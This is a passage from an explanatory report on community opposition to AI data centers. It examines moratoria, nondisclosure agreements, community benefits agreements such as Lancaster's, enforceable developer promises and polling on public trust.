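- **Plain disclosure.** Before approval, residents should be able to find the expected power and water use, backup generation, emissions, noise and grid upgrades, including figures for extreme heat and outages lasting several days.
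- **Enforceable promises.** Commitments should be measurable, have deadlines and be open to audit.
- **Independent advice.** Local governments and residents should have funded experts to help them read the filings.
- **Paid training.** Programs should lead to real jobs and start before construction, with local hiring targets that the public can track.

Noise figures for outages would fill a gap, because a forecast based on testing one generator a month is a poor guide to the noise from all of them running for three days.

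She doesn't say who should pay for the advice. *Powering Progress*, a World Resources Institute guide, suggests that developers pay into a municipal fund that local governments and residents use to hire their own experts. Michigan has a partial precedent in Ellington Township, where a wind developer funded an account for the township's consultants, though residents had no such account.

### Whether a pause prevents the conversation

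Chris Crosby runs the developer Compass Datacenters and accepts much of this criticism. Crosby (2026), in *I’m a data center CEO. Communities deserve better partners, not blanket bans*, admits that some developers treated public engagement as "a box to check". But he argues that blanket moratoria "prevent the conversations needed to earn" trust. He would have communities put five questions to every developer:

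- Who pays for the grid upgrades, and where does the water come from?
- Will the developer own the site for decades or sell it once it has approval?
- Are its commitments binding, and who answers for disruption during construction?
- Which local benefits will arrive, and when?
- Has it built similar projects, and can officials call the communities that host them?

The last question is hard to answer with a slogan, and the answer is easy to check. The question could also be awkward for Compass, given how long residents fought Digital Gateway.

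Crosby's objection to moratoria is only partly convincing. Meetings can continue while a moratorium stops approvals, and Dexter Township invited property owners to comment on its draft rules during its pause. But he has a point about incentives, because a developer that can't get a permit for a year may send its staff somewhere else.

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use it to gather data, make information public and bring legislators, companies and residents together. Otherwise, the conflict is likely to return when the pause ends.

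Supporters of moratoria want binding rules before any more deals. Deanna Noel of the advocacy group Public Citizen explains this position in Heatmap's *The Environmental Group That Wants to Stop Data Centers*. Her first demand is that technology companies pay for their own power infrastructure, and Crosby agrees that developers should. But Crosby would negotiate with good developers now, while Noel would stop every project until the protections are in place.

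Noel's order has a practical advantage because an ordinance binds every applicant, not only the developer that signs a deal. But developers have reason to worry that it could end in a ban. The AI Now Institute's policy toolkit, *Bans and Moratoriums*, recommends pauses of at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part. One of its model cases is Groton, Connecticut, which paused data centers above 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500.

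Better communication may also come too late. In January 2026 more than 230 advocacy groups asked Congress for a complete national moratorium. Uptime Institute's *Project approval will hinge on local benefit guarantees* (2026) concludes that the opposition has become a national movement with "little interest in negotiation", and that the industry's image campaigns won't sway the public. Its title suggests that the research firm is less skeptical of concessions. But national groups don't speak for everyone in a township, where a neighbor may care mostly about the noise.

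Some opponents say openness wouldn't help developers at all. Ginny Marcille-Kerslake, an organizer for Food and Water Watch in Pennsylvania, told Heatmap that "what they're building is not wanted." From the other side of the debate, *The Political Backlash to Data Centers* (Rinehart, 2026) describes a Facebook post about a CyrusOne project in Springfield, Illinois. Commenters worried about water and electricity bills, although the site would recycle its cooling water and the company would pay for the transmission upgrades. A Facebook thread is weak evidence, and the commenters may not have known those facts or believed them.

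### How nondisclosure agreements damage trust

Developers often ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a site. WRI reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with data centers have signed them. Developers have some good reasons for secrecy, since landowners raise their prices when they hear that a large technology company is buying, and competitors watch for new sites. But an official who has signed may be unable to tell constituents who wants to build.

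When Talen Energy wanted hundreds of acres of farmland in Montour County, Pennsylvania, rezoned for industry, residents asked whether the project was for Amazon. Officials would not or could not tell them, partly because a county commissioner had signed an NDA, according to Heatmap. An activist then posted a video, which went viral, arguing that Amazon was probably involved. He cited emails that he said came from records requests. The NDA had not kept Amazon's name out of the debate, and residents now had a reason to doubt their commissioner as well as the developer.

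Secrecy can continue after the deal is signed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten agreements between developers and local governments. The one in DeKalb, Illinois, makes building plans confidential and gives the developer time to redact documents before the city answers a records request. The researchers needed records requests to get some of the agreements, according to the federation's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*.

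A narrower NDA could protect most of what developers need to keep private. WRI would allow temporary confidentiality for land prices, brand identity and intellectual property, but keep figures on water, energy and infrastructure public. It cites Big Rapids Township, Michigan, which it says prohibits blanket NDAs, and reports that legislators in ten states have introduced bills to stop state and municipal employees from signing them. Officials could also require any NDA to expire when the developer files its application, which would let residents learn the company's name before the hearing.

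The industry has no common standard for winning public trust. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Heatmap that developers share "common themes", such as public meetings and information about water use, but that he wouldn't call these an industry best practice.

### What community benefits agreements contain

In a community benefits agreement, a developer promises benefits to a community, which usually agrees in return to support the project or stop opposing it. Money is the most common benefit, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development*. Others include local hiring, job training and property value guarantees, under which the developer protects nearby owners if their property's value falls below an appraised price.

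Who can enforce the agreement depends mainly on who signs it. Residents have to rely on the city to act if the city is the one that signs. A coalition of neighbors and unions that signs can go to court itself, but it needs money for lawyers and may not represent everyone nearby. WRI says private agreements are still rare for data centers. State law can also prevent local governments from requiring these agreements, as it does in Texas.

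The table compares six agreements. The figures come from the Federation of American Scientists, except those for Middlesex Township, which come from its *Community Benefits Agreement* (2026).

| Place | Main payments | Local tax break | Noise | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | None | Existing background level | 20,000 gallons a day per campus |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | 70% rebate for 20 years | No terms | No terms |
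| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | 75–100% of personal property tax for 25 years | 60 dB at homes' property lines | Mostly left to a later plan |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | None | Enclosures and a yearly outside report | Closed-loop cooling |
| Frederick County, Maryland | Over $110 million | None | 55 dBA at the site boundary | Drinking water cut by 80% once a reuse system opens |
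| Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania | $14 million | None | No terms | No terms |

A large payment can come with a much larger tax break. Cedar Rapids expects to rebate about $529 million in property tax to the company, which is paying $18 million into a community fund. That is $29 in rebates for every dollar paid. The rebate isn't all lost revenue, because the company might otherwise have built elsewhere and paid the city nothing. But residents need to know both amounts to judge the deal.

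St. Louis partly protected itself against optimistic tax forecasts. The city expects $432.3 million in local taxes from the project over ten years. From 2029 it will compare actual revenue with the forecast and charge the developer $15,000 for every $100,000 of shortfall, according to WRI. If the project produced no tax at all, the developer would pay about $65 million. The city would still bear 85% of any shortfall, but the charge gives the developer a reason not to inflate its forecast.

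Job promises are usually weaker, but some appear to be binding. In Warrenton, Missouri, the developer must create 35 jobs in each of two phases or make extra payments, and El Paso can reduce its tax rebate if a developer misses its job target. The Federation of American Scientists describes both terms in its notes, although it concludes that none of the ten agreements has binding employment terms.

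An agreement can also protect a developer from a later moratorium. In Frederick County, the developer Catellus gets stable zoning in return for its payments, and the county breaches the contract if it later reduces the site's density or restricts its use. Residents get money and a smaller project, but their elected officials lose much of their freedom to change the rules for the site.

### The Lancaster agreement

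Lancaster's city council approved an agreement with the owners of two planned data center campuses in November 2025, although some residents asked it to delay or reject the deal, according to LancasterOnline's *Lancaster City Council votes to approve data center benefits agreement* (2025). The developer, Chirisa Technology Parks, plans three buildings totaling about two million square feet. The cloud company CoreWeave will be the first tenant.

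The terms below come from the text put to the council, City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025). It runs for 20 years.

| Subject | Limit or sum | Monitoring | If the owner fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $20 million, half to a city clean energy fund and half to a community foundation | Due when two buildings get financing and when they open | City draws on a $20 million letter of credit |
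| Electricity | 100% from clean sources, including purchased certificates | Public report every April | $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts that fall short but cover at least 60% |
| Municipal water | 20,000 gallons a day per campus | No reporting duty | Time to fix it, then a court order |
| Noise | No louder than the quietest hour before construction | Test on completion, then one after a complaint every two years at most | Time to fix it, then a court order |
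| Emergency response | Owner pays city costs above $25,000 per incident | City sends an invoice | Time to fix it, then court action |

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay, so the city can collect without winning a lawsuit. If the letter covers a missed payment, collecting from the bank is the city's only remedy. For most other failures, the owner has 30 days to correct the problem, or 60 if it is making a real effort. After that, the city can ask a court to order the owner to comply or even, according to City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*, to stop operating.

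The $20 million is not certain because it depends on the two buildings on the eastern campus, at $10 million each. The third building, the largest, adds nothing. Columbia Law School puts the total at $20.25 million by adding an early $250,000 payment for planning, but the contract credits that payment against the $20 million.

The water cap is clear and strict. The site's previous user consumed 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day, according to the City of Lancaster. The owners don't have to publish their water use, but the city can presumably read its own meters and could post the figures.

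Both Columbia and the Federation of American Scientists criticize the noise clause for not setting a decibel limit. The omission is less serious than it sounds because the owners must measure the background level before they build, and that level becomes the limit on the noise a campus may add. If the quietest night hour averages 40 dBA, a campus may add 40 dBA of its own, which would raise the total to 43 dBA. The city should publish the measurement so that residents know the limit.

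The clause's main weakness is monitoring, because a family that can't sleep may have to wait up to two years for the next noise test. But the limit applies only to tests the city can demand from the owner, and nothing in the contract appears to stop the city from hiring its own acoustic engineer in the meantime.

The electricity promise is weaker than "100% clean" suggests. An owner can meet it with renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the country, so gas plants on the local grid may still supply the site. An owner who shows a ten-year clean energy contract before the building opens has met the requirement for the full 20 years.

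The biggest gap is the start date. Apart from the $250,000, an owner has no obligations on a campus until every approval is final with no appeal pending, the campus's construction loan has closed and work has begun. A resident named Arcoleo appealed the city's decision that the zoning allowed the data centers. In December, construction had begun on the first site while the appeal was still pending, according to The Keystone's *Lancaster residents oppose plans for new AI data centers* (2025). During an appeal, the owner can argue that the noise and water limits don't yet apply. The city's public summary doesn't mention this condition.

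Lancaster had limited bargaining power. Its zoning officer had decided in February 2025 that the existing code allowed the data centers, so the developer didn't need a rezoning. But it wanted protection from the new rules the city was writing. The city agreed not to apply them to the two sites, as long as the developer filed plans for the western campus within two years. In July 2026 the council passed an amendment that lets both projects continue under the new ordinance (Mahfuz (2026), in *Lancaster City Council votes to pass amendment to regulate data centers*). Given that, $20 million and a strict water cap look like a reasonable result for the city.

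The city did less well on openness. The group Lancaster Stands Up said it received a version of the agreement only two days before the council voted, according to Columbia Law School. The committee that will spend the foundation's half of the money includes the owners' representatives but has no seat reserved for a neighbor. Before the deal, the companies had not answered LancasterOnline's questions about their noise study, and the city had not asked for a copy.

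### Making promises that both sides can live with

Liskow's advice to avoid promises that a court might enforce conflicts less than it seems to with Sanders's call for enforceable ones, because vague promises should worry Liskow most. If a developer tells a hearing that neighbors "won't notice" the building, a jury may later decide what that meant. A noise limit of 50 dBA at the property line leaves much less to argue about.

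A written contract can limit the risk by fixing the number to be met, where and how it is measured, the time allowed for repairs, the payment for a violation and the end date. Lancaster's contract also replaces all earlier promises between the parties and gives outsiders no right to enforce it. Liskow's clients would welcome both clauses. Sanders would probably accept replacing earlier promises with better ones, but object that residents must depend entirely on the city to enforce the contract.

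Suppose a contract limits night noise to 50 dBA, averaged over an hour, and an independent monitor publishes every reading. The company has 30 days to fix a violation and then pays $5,000 for each further night over the limit, up to $500,000 a year. Residents can see whether the company is keeping its promise, and the company can budget for the maximum annual payment.

Because the payments are capped, the company may find it cheaper to keep paying than to fix the noise. If quieter fans cost $3 million, it could pay the maximum for six years before spending that much. The city therefore also needs the right to seek a court order if violations continue. The payment should reflect a reasonable estimate of the harm, because courts often refuse to enforce payments meant only to punish.

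Residents can have a role without an open-ended right to sue. The contract could let a set number of households demand a noise test, or require the city to explain in writing why it won't enforce a limit. WRI suggests an advisory board with seats for residents and the power to order audits and trigger penalties. A developer is more likely to accept such a board if the penalties have a cap.

The company that makes a promise also needs enough money to keep it. Lancaster's three owners are separate limited liability companies, and the contract limits their liability to their interest in the property. A construction lender would probably have the first claim on that interest. The letters of credit secure the payments but not repairs to reduce noise. WRI recommends that the parent company also sign, and that every duty pass automatically to a buyer or tenant.

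A contract doesn't settle nuisance claims by neighbors who never signed it, and a recorded violation could help them in court. Liskow's concern therefore remains, but a developer that expects to meet its own forecast risks much less by putting it in writing.

### Voluntary pledges

Many promises that companies make to host communities are not contracts. Mark Drapeau, a founding partner of the firm Veleonis, wants companies to pay the costs they create and publish verifiable data in return for stable rules and faster reviews. The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge asks companies to cover their own power costs, but Drapeau (2026) argues in *The data-center backlash has broken into the midterms* that the pledge needs the backing of binding utility contracts.

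His example is the utility AEP Ohio, where developers first requested more than 30,000 MW. Requests fell to about 13,000 MW when developers had to pay for a study, and they ultimately signed contracts for 5,642 MW under new terms. Most of the dropped requests were probably speculative rather than broken promises, but requiring payment still gave the utility a much better picture of demand than developers' plans had.

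Pennsylvania is trying to attach consequences to such promises. Governor Josh Shapiro took AI data centers out of the state's fast-track program and barred state agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements. He also set standards on power, water, local approval and community benefits. Developers must meet them to qualify for certain state tax incentives, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

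In late October, none of the projects that had been on the fast track had signed up to Shapiro's data center standards (Malone, 2026, *Shapiro’s pivot*). On December 4, QTS agreed to the standards, and Amazon agreed to them for projects in three northeastern counties (Jad, 2026, *Developers, including Amazon, are aligning with Shapiro’s data center requirements*). It is too early to know whether this will change how residents there see the projects. The standards may matter less where a developer doesn't need the incentives.

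### Whether engagement changes decisions

Polls show that developers start with little goodwill. Gallup found that 71% of Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, according to Drapeau. In his own firm's survey of 1,566 voters, three in four either named no company they would trust to run one responsibly or weren't sure.

Some opposition seems to depend on the terms. Chris Jordan of the National League of Cities said that a third of Americans support data centers, but that an extra $10 a month on their electricity bills would cut that support roughly in half (Lee (2026), in *Experts Say Data Centers Face Permitting, Economic, and Community Support Obstacles*). That suggests a developer can lose supporters by shifting its costs to them, though it doesn't show that paying its own costs would win over opponents.

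Campaigners' polling claims need careful reading. Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Boom Strains Communities, Some Panelists Say* (2026) quotes a Sierra Club official in Virginia who said approval had collapsed "from 62 percent unconcerned to a 23 percent approval rating". The two figures measure different things, because a person can be unconcerned about data centers without approving of them.

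Cash appears to be a poor substitute for public trust. In October 2026, Heatmap asked 2,500 registered voters what one-time payment they would accept for a data center near them. A majority said no amount would be enough. Among those who would accept a payment, the median was about $10,000. Paying that to 1,000 households would cost $10 million, half of what Lancaster's developer promised, so price isn't the main obstacle.

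Developers' actual offers have drawn similar reactions. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, NorthPoint proposed giving residents $10,000 each, and some compared the offer to a bribe. In De Soto, Kansas, Digital Realty's offer of $1,000 a year in tax credits for ten years got mixed reviews. Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes such payments, told Heatmap that the poll might have gone better if it had asked about permanent dividends, though nobody seems to have tested that.

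Several contested projects have gone ahead with large concessions, but the timing makes it hard to credit the concessions for that. Lancaster's zoning already allowed its data centers. Frederick County had approved its development before Catellus agreed to pay more than $110 million and cut the project by nearly 20%, according to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026). Saline Township's $14 million came from settling a lawsuit.

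Middlesex Township comes closer to a test. Its supervisors approved a major data center plan 2–0 despite opposition, and the project came with a $14 million agreement (WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026)). But the township had given preliminary approvals months earlier, and the developer had already started substantial construction. The agreement also provides for more lawsuits by holding its payments in escrow until every legal challenge is resolved, so neighbors may blame residents who appeal for delaying the money.

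A generous agreement doesn't always end opposition. Festus negotiated $45 million and still faces the twelve-count complaint over how officials handled the deal. Projects can also proceed despite distrust. In Upper Burrell, Pennsylvania, a data center kept advancing in September 2026 despite a moratorium, a lawsuit and residents' demands for transparency (Hollie (2026), in *Upper Burrell residents decry transparency as data center progresses despite moratorium*). In Heatmap's data, lack of transparency is among the five most common complaints about both approved and canceled projects, so that complaint alone doesn't predict which projects will fail.

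Cases where officials refused a project after a serious offer are even harder to study, because a developer may not put its best terms in writing until approval looks likely. Signed agreements are therefore a misleading sample, since they leave out the offers that failed. A useful study would record what each developer disclosed and offered before the vote, then compare the projects officials approved with similar ones they refused.

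So far, the evidence that early engagement changes decisions consists of individual cases and the opinions of people involved in them. Local officials told the Federation of American Scientists that complaints about specific problems such as noise had turned into blanket opposition within the past six to twelve months. If they are right, a developer who addresses those complaints may persuade fewer people than it would have in 2025.

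There is even less evidence on whether companies keep their promises. Lancaster's first phase is due to open in summer 2027, according to WITF's *Lancaster city data centers face zoning hearing, possible new regulations* (2025), so nobody has yet tested its noise and water limits on a running data center.
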